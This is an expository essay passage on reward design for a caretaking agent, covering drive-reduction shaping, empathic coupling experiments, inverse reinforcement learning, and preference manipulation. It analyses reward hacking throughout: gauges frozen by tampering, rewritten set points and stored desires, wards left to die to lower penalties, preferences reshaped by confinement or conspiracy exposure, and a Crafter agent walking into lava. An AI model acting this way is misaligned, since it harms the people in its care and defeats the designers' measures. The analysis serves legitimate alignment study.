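Shaping helps explain the result. If the designer gives each state a potential of −D, the safe hint of Ng, Harada and Russell is D(before) − γD(after). The drive-reduction reward equals that hint minus (1 − γ)D(after). The hint cancels over an episode, provided that every plan ends at the same potential, so only the small remainder distinguishes a comfortable life from a hungry one. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, for shaping in general, an agent can earn positive hints at some steps of a loop but can't raise its total by going round it.

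That protection depends on penalizing the carer for increases in drive as much as rewarding it for reductions. If a designer who wanted to reward relief counted only the reductions, FAMINE would score 32, HELP 5 and CONFINE 0, and the carer would learn to starve the ward to have more hunger to relieve.

The proof also assumes that every path ends at the set point. If a ward dies of hunger, its path ends elsewhere, and the designer has to choose between rewarding drive reduction and penalising the drive at every step. With γ = 0.99, a carer that minimises the discounted sum of drives chooses LEAVE ALONE over FAMINE (about 53 against 57), but one that maximises drive reduction chooses FAMINE (about −0.6 against −24).

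### Coupling the carer to the ward

Yoshida and Man gave the carer a body of its own to look after and then tied the ward's needs to it. In the coupled versions of their experiments, the carer's drive is

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(ward)

and its reward is the reduction in this combined drive. They compared four conditions:

- None: the carer regulates only its own energy.
- Cognitive: the carer also observes the ward's energy, but its drive does not include the ward.
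- Affective: the carer's drive includes the ward's, but the carer does not observe the ward's energy separately.
- Full: the carer has both the coupling and the observation.

Their simplest world imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys passed food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 0.1 chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. The carer either eats, which makes its own energy High, or passes food, which makes the ward's energy High. An agent's drive is −ln P*, where P* is the desirability of its energy state, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and about 3.00 when it is Low.

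A carer without coupling has no reason to pass food, because passing gains it nothing and leaves its own energy exposed to the 0.1 risk. Yoshida and Man make this argument before running the simulation. With a coupling weight of 0.5, feeding a Low ward lowers the carer's drive by half the 2.94 difference, or 1.47. If the carer is High, passing instead of eating raises its own expected drive by only 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29, so a carer that looks one step ahead should pass the food. Any weight above 0.1 would be enough. If both agents are Low, eating lowers the carer's drive by 2.94, so it feeds itself first unless the weight is above 1.

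Two larger worlds make helping harder to learn. In the first, a corridor with five positions, food lies at the right end and the ward is stuck at the left. The carer has to fetch the food, walk to the other end and hand it over without eating it on the way. Energy is now a continuous number with a set point of 0. Each agent loses 0.003 a step and gains 0.1 from a meal, so an unfed ward that starts at the set point reaches the limit of −1 after about 333 steps. The second world is a two-dimensional field where both agents can move, eat and share. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and accidents occasionally drop an agent to that level. Energy falls by 0.001 a step in this world, so the other agent has about 300 steps to bring food to one that can't move.

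Carers helped in all three worlds under the affective and full conditions, and in none under the other two. In the food-sharing world, carers in the affective condition passed food very often because they could not see when the ward needed it. Carers in the full condition were more selective and passed food more often when the ward was Low. The simulation supplied the ward's true energy in these experiments, though Yoshida and Man also tested carers that had to infer it from outward signs.

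The uncoupled carers' failure to help follows almost directly from the set-up. The combined drive is a plain sum, so the carer's reward is its own drive reduction plus half the ward's. This has the same form as own reward + w × the ward's reward, with drive reduction as the ward's reward. Without the second term, a carer gets no reward from the ward's recovery, however well it can see the ward's energy. In an earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond an individual's own homeostasis, which is a fair description of what they added. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites the result in support of a wider theory that care grows out of having a vulnerable body, but the uncoupled carers also had vulnerable bodies and let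 the ward starve. The more informative result is that the coupled signal was enough for agents to learn a long errand such as fetching and carrying.

Two features of the design make it hard to say how much the coupling helps. The first is that either agent's failure ends the episode for both. This did not make the uncoupled carers helpful, probably because they had little reward to lose, since an agent that eats at every step keeps its drive flat and earns nothing. But a coupled carer loses the chance to earn 1.47 if the world resets before it has fed a Low ward. The reset gives it a deadline, and the experiments do not separate the deadline's effect from the coupling's.

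The other is the main measure of success, which is how long both agents survive. In the food-sharing world, where only ten Low steps in a row count as failure, a ward that spent nine steps in every ten at Low would survive to the limit of 2,000 steps and count as a complete success. Yoshida and Man also report how often the ward was Low and, for the corridor, average drives. In the corridor's affective condition, the ward's drive varied widely, which survival time alone would not have shown. They attribute this variation to the carer feeding the ward without knowing its energy level.

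### Sanyal's experiments without a shared ending

Sanyal removes the deadline by letting the carer's episode continue if the ward dies. This is a single-author study of a hand-built controller that plans ahead and does not learn. It is also deterministic, and 64 runs with different random seeds gave identical results, so each condition provides only one data point.

Distress in this model is the shortfall of energy below the set point, with any surplus counted as zero. The carer's distress is its own shortfall + λ × the ward's, where λ is the coupling strength. This sum feeds into the carer's predictions about its own internal state, and the planner scores only those predictions. In a one-step task, the carer has one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and the ward has an energy of 0.20. The carer switches from eating the food to passing it when λ reaches about 0.91. In Yoshida and Man's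 first world, a λ of 0.1 is enough for a well-fed carer. The threshold is much higher here mainly because this carer is hungry too.

At λ = 0.95, the carer passes the food and ends with an energy of 0.54, while the ward ends with 0.44. Without coupling (λ = 0), the carer eats the food and ends with 0.79, leaving the ward with 0.19. Coupling changes who gets the food, but the two energies add up to 0.98 in both cases. Letting the carer observe the ward without coupling makes no difference. Sanyal explains that setting λ to 0 removes the only path by which the ward's state could affect the score, so the result does not show that observation could never lead to helping in a richer agent.

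A second task puts food at one end of a corridor, the ward at the other and a hazard between them. An uncoupled carer fetches the food and eats it, while a coupled one carries it to the ward and hands it over at step 9 of 18. Sanyal then damages the controller to see what the helping depends on. The carer still helps after a sham operation that changes nothing, but stops when the coupling is switched off. It also stops when the partner signal is shuffled, which gives an otherwise unchanged coupling the wrong value for the ward's energy. The carer therefore needs accurate information about the ward, not just an extra source of distress.

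The corridor results show only a modest benefit to the ward's welfare. Sanyal counts a rescue whenever a food transfer raises the ward's energy above its starting level, even if it doesn't return to the set point. The coupled carer rescues the ward every time by that definition. The ward ends at 0.27, compared with 0.02 when nobody helps, and the carer ends at 0.605 instead of 0.745.

Sanyal also varied λ from 0 to 1 under three levels of metabolic load, which changes how fast the agents burn energy and how much they gain from food. Under low load, the carer helped at every tested value from 0.25 upwards, but under medium and high load it didn't help at any tested value. A carer's neglect of its ward therefore doesn't prove that the coupling is too weak. Helping may take more time or energy than the carer has, and a larger weight would not fix that.

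### Gauges and set points

A carer coupled to the ward's energy needs some reading of it. Suppose the garden has a gauge that reports the ward's energy, and the carer can freeze the gauge at 5. If it does so and brings no meals, the gauge reads 5 at every step and the recorded deviation is 0, even though the ward dies at the end of step 5. That deviation is the same as CONFINE's and better than HELP's. If bringing meals has any downside for the carer, freezing the gauge is its best plan. Everitt and colleagues call this RF-input tampering, and the doctored location sensor is another example.

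The designer can make this harder by choosing carefully where to take the reading. A running simulation stores the ward's energy as a number, and the rule that decides whether the ward dies uses that number. If the carer writes 5 into it, the ward really does have 5 units of energy and will live. Writing to a reward register falsifies a record, but writing to the energy variable is just an unusual way of feeding the ward. The danger comes from copies, such as a gauge, a log or the carer's own estimate, which can differ from the number that the world's rules use. (A carer for real people will only ever have copies.)

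The ward's own sense of how well it is eating is one of these copies. Keramati and Gutkin propose that animals judge food by taste, before digestion has had any effect, and that saccharin appeals to them because they overestimate how much it will reduce the drive. If a carer earned the reward that the ward computes when it tastes food, the carer could feed it sweetener until it starved. The ward can also underestimate its intake. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, thirsty animals did not learn to press a key that sent water straight to the stomach, although this water did quench their thirst. Under the same measure, a carer that kept a ward alive by tube would earn no reward.

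Rich food also distorts the reading. Keramati and Gutkin represent it by adding a bonus T to the reward for a meal of size K, and show that with a squared drive this has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K). If a ward with a set point of 5 gets a bonus of 4 for a meal of size 2, it will behave as though its set point were 6. A carer that inferred the set point from the ward's appetite would overfeed it.

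The carer can also lower the drive by changing the set point. If the program reads the set point from the ward's memory, the carer can write 1 there, keep the ward at energy 1 and record a drive of 0. Keramati and Gutkin hold the set point fixed but suggest that one which adapts to experience might explain drug tolerance. If the set point adapted, a carer without access to the memory could underfeed the ward until the ward got used to being hungry. A carer that can edit its own coupling could more simply set the weight to 0, so that the ward no longer distresses it.

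### Putting a price on death

The weight of 1 − γ makes drive reduction a weak signal of how a ward fares along the way, so a designer may prefer to have the carer minimise the ward's summed drive directly, which counts every hungry step in full. But the sum stops when the ward dies, so an earlier death can give a lower total and be scored as an improvement.

Suppose food is so scarce that the carer can bring only 1 unit a step, enough to hold a ward at energy 1 but not to raise it. The ward is 4 units short at every step, so its squared shortfalls over ten steps sum to 10 × 4² = 160. The sum is only 55 for a ward that starves from energy 5, as in LEAVE ALONE. If the ward starts at 1 and the carer brings nothing, it dies at the end of the first step and the sum is 25. The carer therefore minimises the sum by withholding food from a ward it could have kept alive. The plans in the original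 table didn't show this because there was enough food to keep the ward at or near its set point.

Death has an implicit value of 0, as in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In terms of drive, this means a dead ward counts as being at its set point forever. The problem is also known in other parts of machine learning, and *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls it termination bias.

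Rewarding drive reduction avoids this particular case. Holding the ward at energy 1 leaves its drive unchanged and earns 0, whereas letting it starve raises the drive from 16 to 25 and earns −9. But the −9 arises only because the ward's energy falls before it dies. If the garden has a pit that kills instantly, a ward that falls in on the first step with its energy still at 5 has a total drive reduction of 0. HELP's total is −0.34 with γ = 0.9, so a carer that maximises drive reduction will choose the pit over HELP.

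Something close to this happened in an experiment with a single agent. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. It earned a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 whenever its health rose or fell. Once few achievements remained, health was almost the only source of reward, and because later rewards were discounted, losing a point of health and regaining it later was a net loss. Entering lava ended the episode with no penalty, and 69% of 10,000 test episodes ended that way.

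The agent's condition just before those deaths suggests that they weren't accidents, although some may have been. In 99.2% of cases its food, water or energy was at 2 or below, so it was close to losing health, and in 57.2% its health was still full. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and improved at the two hardest tasks. A carer that received its ward's health changes as reward would likewise have an incentive to let the ward die before its health fell.

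The designer therefore has to penalize death, and there are several ways to do so. One is to continue the sum after death, with the dead ward's energy fixed at 0. Starving the ward that began at energy 1 then gives a total of 10 × 25 = 250, more than the 160 for keeping it alive. Sanyal's model is similar, because a ward at zero energy keeps adding its full shortfall to the carer's distress. For a ward that dies in the pit, the designer has to set the energy to 0 explicitly, since its last true reading was 5.

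Alternatively, the designer can apply a fixed penalty at death or give a bonus for every step of life. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) mentions both remedies for simulated bodies that end an episode early to avoid further penalties. A fixed penalty has to suit the length of the episode. It must exceed 135 over ten steps, or 1,575 over a hundred, before keeping the hungry ward alive scores better than letting it die. A penalty that works in short training runs may be too small when the carer looks after a ward for longer.

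The penalty for death also affects how cautious an agent is while everyone is still alive. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) simulates agents that must find food before their energy runs out. Some of them use active inference, a method in which an agent tries to reach states it is built to prefer while also reducing its uncertainty. How much these agents explore and how much they avoid risk depends on the value the designer assigns to running out of energy. A carer with a very high penalty for the ward's death has a similar reason to avoid risk, and might keep the ward in the den if the garden is even slightly dangerous. It will also keep a ward at energy 1 for as long as it can. The designer judges whether such a life is better than none when setting the penalty, since this can't be determined from the energy readings.

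### Needs that nobody listed

CONFINE still beats HELP on energy by 5 points, with no tampering and no deaths. The designer could remove the difference by treating any energy from 4 to 6 as perfectly good. HELP and CONFINE would then tie at 0, and the carer would have no preference between an open door and a locked one, so it would leave the door shut if opening it took any effort.

The theory has the same gap as the example. Keramati and Gutkin say their account covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and they name social and novelty rewards as a key challenge for the future. A list of set points for food, water and warmth leaves out play, company and whatever the ward is trying to achieve.

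One reply is to add more variables. Agents in *Evolutionary Recurrent Decision Model in Developing Adaptive and Maladaptive Behaviors* (2026) have a variable for belonging as well as one for physical fitness, and an episode ends with a penalty of 20 if either reaches 0. Zero belonging represents social exile. For the garden, the designer could add a variable that is 1 when the ward is in the garden and 0 when it is in the den, with a set point of 1. The penalty for CONFINE would then be 10 and the penalty for HELP would still be 5, so the carer would open the door.

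Adding a variable works when the designer knows what is missing, but the new variable needs a weight. At any weight below 0.5 the carer goes back to CONFINE, so the designer has to decide how much hunger an outing is worth. Each new variable also gives the carer another reading it could falsify. For example, if belonging is measured by counting nearby agents, the carer could raise it by surrounding the ward with dummies.

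The drive formula can also cause trouble with several variables. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents with n > m > 1 so that a strong need weakens the reward for meeting a different one, as when a hungry animal loses interest in sex. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single variable is the squared distance from its setpoint. If a ward is 2 units short of food and has plenty of water, a meal that supplies 2 units lowers its drive by 4. If another ward is equally hungry and also 3 units short of water, the same meal lowers its drive by only 0.85, from 9.85 to 9. A carer following this formula with one meal and no water would therefore feed the ward that is better off. That makes the formula a poor rule for deciding whom to help, though it may be a good model of what motivates an animal. With m = 1, the drive adds up the needs separately, and the meal lowers both wards' drives by the same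 amount.

Some goods don't have a set point. Too much food is bad for the ward, but it isn't clear that there is an amount of knowledge or friendship beyond which more is a deviation. The drive also can't fall below 0, so no life can score better than one in which nothing is wrong. A ward that had every need met would score the same whether it spent its time exploring or sitting in the den.

Goals are harder still to fit into the list, because they differ between wards and change over time. A ward may want to reach the far corner of the garden today and have no interest in it tomorrow. The designer could give the ward a variable for distance from the corner, with a set point of 0, but would have to replace both as soon as the ward wanted something else. To know when, the designer would need evidence of what the ward wants, which its energy level doesn't provide.

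## Pointing to what it chooses

A ward's choices may be the best evidence of what it wants. In the garden example, the ward always leaves the den when the door is open. A carer that watched it could conclude that it prefers the garden and keep the door open, even though the carer's goal doesn't mention the garden. The same carer could look after another ward with different tastes.

Economists have used choices this way since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson set out to explain what shoppers buy without making any claim about pleasure. In his theory of revealed preference, a shopper who buys apples when she could have afforded pears reveals that she prefers the apples. To be consistent, she must not buy the pears on another day when she could have afforded the apples. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no circles (apples over pears, pears over plums, plums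 over apples), some utility function fits it. A utility function gives each basket of goods a number, and the shopper buys the affordable basket with the highest number. The theorem does not establish whether that basket is also the best one for her.

### From behaviour to a reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine version of this idea, a learner watches an agent's behaviour and works out a reward that would explain it. In an example from the University of Washington, a robot watches professional tennis players and infers that they are trying to score points.

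The learner records what the ward does in each state and proposes a reward function. It then predicts how an agent with that reward function would behave, and adjusts the function until the prediction matches the record. The designer can give the final reward function to the carer to maximise.

To make the prediction, the learner needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. A common one is noisy rationality, which makes the probability of each choice proportional to e raised to its value. If the ward strays into the den one step in ten, it picks the garden nine times as often as the den, so the garden's value must exceed the den's by ln 9, or about 2.2. This assumption treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, so a clumsy ward that loves the garden and a careful ward that mildly likes it can get the same number.

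The learner also has to know what else the ward could have done. Suppose it starts by considering two possibilities equally likely: the ward likes the garden and goes there 90% of the time, or it likes the den and stays there 90% of the time. Under CONFINE, the door is locked and the ward spends all ten steps in the den. A learner that ignores the lock treats each step as a free choice and multiplies the odds that the ward likes the den by 0.9/0.1 = 9. After ten steps, the odds are about 3.5 billion to one. A learner that takes the lock into account expects to see the ward in the den whichever place it likes, so the odds stay even. If the carer acts on the mistaken conclusion, it will keep the door shut, and every further step in the den will seem to confirm that the ward likes it there.

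Even an accurate record covers only the options the ward can bring about for itself. The ward goes to the garden whether or not the carer brings meals, so the learner can't infer anything about food from its behaviour. The designer could put a lever in the den that drops a meal and program the ward to use it. If the ward left the garden to pull the lever only when its energy fell below 3, the learner could start to estimate how much hunger an outing is worth to the ward, a weight that the homeostatic measure requires but can't supply.

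### One behaviour, many rewards

Even when the learner knows about the door, more than one reward fits what it sees. If every reward is 0, every policy earns the same total, so any behaviour is optimal. Early methods avoided this answer by choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, such a method would give the garden 1 and the den −1. But this is only a convention, and the rewards of −1 and −2 that earlier led the carer to let the ward starve fit the ward's behaviour just as well.

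These ambiguities arise even for a ward that plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a worse ambiguity. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's biases. The observer sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward.

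They construct three extreme readings that fit any behaviour:

- Rational: whatever the agent does in each state earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the agent picks the action with the highest reward.
- Anti-rational: whatever the agent does earns −1, anything else earns 0, and the agent picks the action with the lowest reward.
- Indifferent: everything earns 0, and the agent behaves as it does regardless.

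The table applies these readings, as well as the natural reading and its mirror image, to the garden. The totals use γ = 1 and count death as 0.

| Reading of the ward | HELP | CONFINE | LEAVE ALONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Anti-rational | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes the garden (1 a step there), plans well | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Hates the garden (−1 a step there), plans backwards | −10 | 0 | −5 |

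All five readings predict the ward's behaviour exactly. On the rational reading, a ward locked in the den is as satisfied as one in the garden, because whatever it does in the den counts as satisfying it. On the anti-rational reading, it is better to let the ward die early. A carer that accepted the last reading would lock the door, believing that this was good for the ward.

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state. They also cite a result about corrupted rewards, which here means that any policy the carer adopts will do at least half as badly as the worst possible case under some reward function.

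Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits the agent's behaviour also contains a description of it, since running the planner on the reward produces that behaviour. The extreme readings add almost nothing to this description, so they are among the shortest available. A sensible account of a human being needs much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the shift is smaller for wine. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward barely changes the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

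### Assumptions that restore an answer

The observer therefore has to assume something that the behaviour does not show. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they include a view about what counts as acting sensibly.

One such assumption, noisy rationality, rules out the backwards planner and lets a learner with enough data identify which options the ward prefers. But it allows only for random slips, so the learner interprets any systematic mistake as a preference. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mentions a learner of this kind that would conclude that a weak chess player is trying to lose.

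The designer can instead assume that the agent has particular biases. Some researchers have inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. But somebody has to decide which departures from perfect planning count as biases, and people disagree about this. Armstrong and Mindermann describe research by Slovic and Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known gambling puzzle, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

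Another way out, in a simulation, is to read the ward's program. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. In the first case, her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. In the second, it estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. We can tell the two programs apart by reading the code, as long as the variables mean what their names suggest.

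The theorem therefore matters less for a ward whose planner the designer wrote than for a person. But a designer who can read the planner can usually read the reward too, and then does not need to infer it. Inference is more useful when training has produced wants that nobody wrote down, or when the carer will later look after people.

### Choices that do not serve the chooser

Even if the learner gets the ward's preferences exactly right, the ward may still choose badly for itself. If it walks into a hidden pit while crossing the garden, it did not choose to fall, but a record of only states and actions makes the pit look like its destination. A learner could correct for this by modelling what the ward believes, but it would then have to infer both beliefs and preferences from the same behaviour.

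Compulsion is harder to correct for, since the ward may know what will happen. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who eats a doughnut after saying that they would not want to. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict. A choice shows which layer prevailed, but it may have prevailed only because the person was tired or hungry.

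An agent may also choose something for reasons other than its own welfare. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", where he distinguished sympathy from commitment. If you relieve another person's suffering because it makes you miserable, you act from sympathy, and you gain too. Commitment is when you relieve it because you think it is wrong, even though you would have been better off doing something else. Revealed preference treats both choices as evidence of what is best for you, but Sen argued that choices made from commitment aren't reliable evidence of that.

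In an experiment that the University of Washington reported in December 2025, agents learned this kind of generosity from people's play through inverse reinforcement learning. The researchers recruited 190 adults who identified as white and 110 who identified as Latino to play a version of Overcooked, a video game about making soup. Players could give onions to another player who had further to walk, but would then deliver less soup themselves. The Latino group gave more on average. An agent trained on that group's play gave away more onions than one trained on the other group's, and was more generous in a separate task about donating money.

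This is a good result for a designer who wants an agent to learn how much a group of people helps others. As a measure of the players' own welfare, the same reward would count each onion given away as a gain to the giver, whether the giver enjoyed helping or only felt obliged to. It would also cause double counting if a carer looked after both players and added up their rewards, because the receiver's benefit would appear in the giver's reward as well. (The other player was in fact a bot programmed to ask for help, which the participants did not know, so some of the generosity rested on a false belief.)

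### Preferences that fit the cage

The ward's preferences may result from its confinement. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster examined preferences that adapt to what is available, like those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The preferences of a ward that learns from experience could easily adapt in the same way. Suppose walking to the door takes a little effort and the door has been locked for a thousand steps. The ward learns that the walk brings nothing and stops going. If the carer then unlocks the door, the ward stays in the den, and a learner that checks the lock will record that the ward freely chose the den.

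That record is accurate, but the carer would be wrong to infer that the den suits the ward. Elster distinguished this kind of adaptation from deliberately deciding to want what one can have, and from learning from experiencing both alternatives. A designer can test for such adaptation by leading the ward into the garden, leaving it there for a while, and then letting it choose between the garden and the den. If it chooses the garden from then on, its earlier choice depended on the lock. Kanwal and Tran point to feminist and critical race scholars, who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and how readily they obey or speak up for themselves.

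Adapted preferences aren't always defective, though. Someone who gives up an impossible ambition and comes to love another occupation may have nothing to regret. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defends many such preferences as rational and suggests asking whether the person endorses them on reflection. A ward with two rooms and one energy variable can't reflect, so its designer would have to make that judgement for it.

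### A carer that changes what the ward wants

Preferences can adapt without anyone intending it, but a carer scored on satisfied preferences has a reason to change them deliberately. The carer can lock the ward in a room until the ward stops trying the door, and then unlock it. The ward will then stay in the room even though it could leave, so a measure of satisfied choices gives the carer a perfect score.

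Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which the reward function can change during an episode, partly because of what the AI does. In one of their cases, an AI chooses at each step between showing a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Bob originally values the AI doing nothing at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. Once converted, he values the AI doing nothing at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

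Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's evaluations at the time of each step. If it never shows him conspiracies, the total over T steps is 10T. If it always does, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100, for a total of 100T − 200. Never showing them gives the higher total over two steps (20 versus 0), but always showing them gives the higher total over three steps (100 versus 30) and over ten (800 versus 100). With three or more steps, the AI therefore converts Bob against his wishes, because the converted Bob gives higher evaluations.

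The obvious response is to count a different set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities on several cases. In one, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet. If the AI encourages him, he will become one and hate it.

| Objective | Which preferences score the outcome | Bob, starting unconverted | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
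| Real-time | Those held at each step | Convert | Leave alone |
| Final | Those held at the end | Convert | Encourage until the last step |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Constrained real-time | Those held at each step, with influence on them forbidden | Leave alone | Leave alone |
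| Myopic | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Leave alone | Encourage |
| Privileged | One set that the designer chooses | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All reachable sets, none of which may lose compared with inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he doesn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he does, the AI will keep him that way, and will convert him again if he happens to recover. Under constrained real-time and ParetoUD, the AI avoids harm in both cases, but it does so by doing nothing.

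Inaction is less attractive in another case, where Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she is glad of them. The states, actions and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case, so any rule based only on these must treat Bob and Diana alike. Many people would protect Bob and at least consider nudging Diana. To treat them differently, the designer must also specify why conspiracies and exercise differ.

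A defender of real-time reward could object that if conversion is so bad for Bob, the original Bob should score it much lower than −100 when he has many steps ahead of him. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the evaluations also assumes that a point means the same to both versions of Bob, which is the same problem as comparing two wards.

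ParetoUD does better in the garden. Suppose long confinement could turn a ward that likes the garden into one that likes the den, and each action scores 1 for every step the ward spends in its preferred room. LEAVE ALONE, which counts as inaction, scores 5 for the garden-lover and 0 for the den-lover. HELP scores 10 and 0. Neither possible self loses by accepting the meals, so the rule can recommend HELP. CONFINE scores 0 and 10, and the rule rejects it because the garden-lover loses 5 compared with inaction. The rule could not recommend any useful action if each one pleased one self and displeased the other.

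Armstrong and Mindermann show that a carer's uncertainty can also encourage manipulation. Suppose the carer can replace the ward's wants with ones that are very easy to satisfy, and thinks there is a small chance the new wants would be genuine. If the replacement is only slightly bad by the standard of the old wants, the small chance of a large gain can make it worthwhile. And if the ward plans badly, a carer that knows the ward's wants will satisfy them better by taking over its decisions than by leaving it in control.

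Kanwal and Tran address changing preferences by proposing to regulate how they develop over time, since any system that interacts with people will affect what they want. Under their proposal, a person's values should stay coherent, rest on accurate beliefs, be free of manipulation, and be ones the person endorses on reflection. They note that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose, which makes a ban on all influence look too strict. Their proposal fits the difference between Bob and Diana better than a rule about which self's preferences count. But a carer would need a way to measure each condition, and a manipulated ward might sincerely endorse its new values.

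### The ward's own view

Despite these gaps, a designer has reason to consider the ward's preferences rather than decide directly what is good for it. One reason is practical, since the ward may respond to things the designer never thought of. Another is respect. The economist John Harsanyi argued that the ultimate test of what is good for a person must be that person's own wants, and an adult who gets something she doesn't want "for her own good" has a reasonable complaint. For a ward that represents people, this is a strong reason to give its choices weight even when the carer thinks they are mistaken.

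Harsanyi counted the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully, and was in a good state to choose, which can differ from her actual preferences. Idealising preferences this way removes many of the gaps between choice and welfare. The ward would avoid the pit if it knew the pit was there, and the doughnut eater would keep to the plan.

It is hard to find out what the idealised ward would want. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to do it. The carer could correct the ward's actual choices for every bias, which brings back the problem of separating the planner from the reward. Or it could put the ward in ideal conditions and ask, but those conditions don't exist. One philosophical version of these conditions requires an observer who knows and perceives everything.

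In the garden, the designer also can't use the ward's uninformed choices to predict what it would choose if fully informed. Those choices are the same whether its rewards are 1 and 0 or −1 and −2, but a fully informed ward would want the meals in the first case and refuse them in the second. The designer could find out what the informed choice would be by giving the ward a meal lever that it understood. For more complex agents, ideal conditions may also change who is choosing. A version of a person who knew everything might have so little in common with the actual person that its preferences would be a poor guide to what suits them.

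### Desires stored as text

In some simulations the ward's desires are written in sentences anyone can read. In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Google built a simulated town called Smallville, whose characters run on a large language model, a neural network that produces text. Each character starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the character's observations to a file called the memory stream. The model scores these memories for importance, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them, and writes a plan for the day. One character, whose goal was to organise a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident of the town and asked what activities they would like.

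Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that characters like this have desires and can therefore have wellbeing. The best candidate for a desire is a stored sentence of the form "You desire that P". They check this against the main philosophical theories of desire. On one theory, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the party planner acts this way. On another, an agent has the desires that make sense of its behaviour, and the invitations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. On a third, a desire requires an internal representation with the right content and the right effects on action, which the stored sentence appears to be. If welfare is the satisfaction of desires, the character's life goes better when the party goes ahead.

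The usual objection is that nothing can be good or bad for a character without experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that it is an open question whether such characters are conscious, and that consciousness may not be necessary for wellbeing. A desire can be satisfied without its owner noticing, and they think anything that can possess such a good has wellbeing. They also imagine a being that behaves like a human but experiences nothing, then give it one constant experience of a blank white field. If the being had no wellbeing before, they say, this experience would not give it any.

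That example shows that an irrelevant experience makes no difference. It does not rule out the view that a satisfied desire is good for someone only if the wanting involves some feeling, which the experience of a white field does not supply. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard their argument as inconclusive but recommend extreme caution even if the probability that such systems have wellbeing is fairly low.

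Stored desires appeal to designers because the carer can read them without inferring anything, but they are also very easy to game. A carer can change "You desire to be in the garden" to "You desire to be in the den" and keep the door shut, which is the same kind of tampering as rewriting the reward register. If the measure is the share of desires that are satisfied, the carer can keep the original desire and add 99 that are already satisfied, such as a desire for the den to have walls. The ward then scores 99% without leaving the den.

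Stated desires can also differ from choices when nobody has interfered. Suppose the ward's file includes a sentence stating that it wants to be in the garden, but the ward stays in the den even though the door is open. The program may not have retrieved that sentence when the model wrote the day's plan, or another file may wrongly list the door as locked. The designer can check by including the sentence in the model's prompt, correcting the false belief, and running the day again. The designer can also delete the sentence and see whether anything changes. If the sentence doesn't affect what the ward does under any conditions, it doesn't count as a desire under any of the three theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use, and the carer has little reason to treat it as one.

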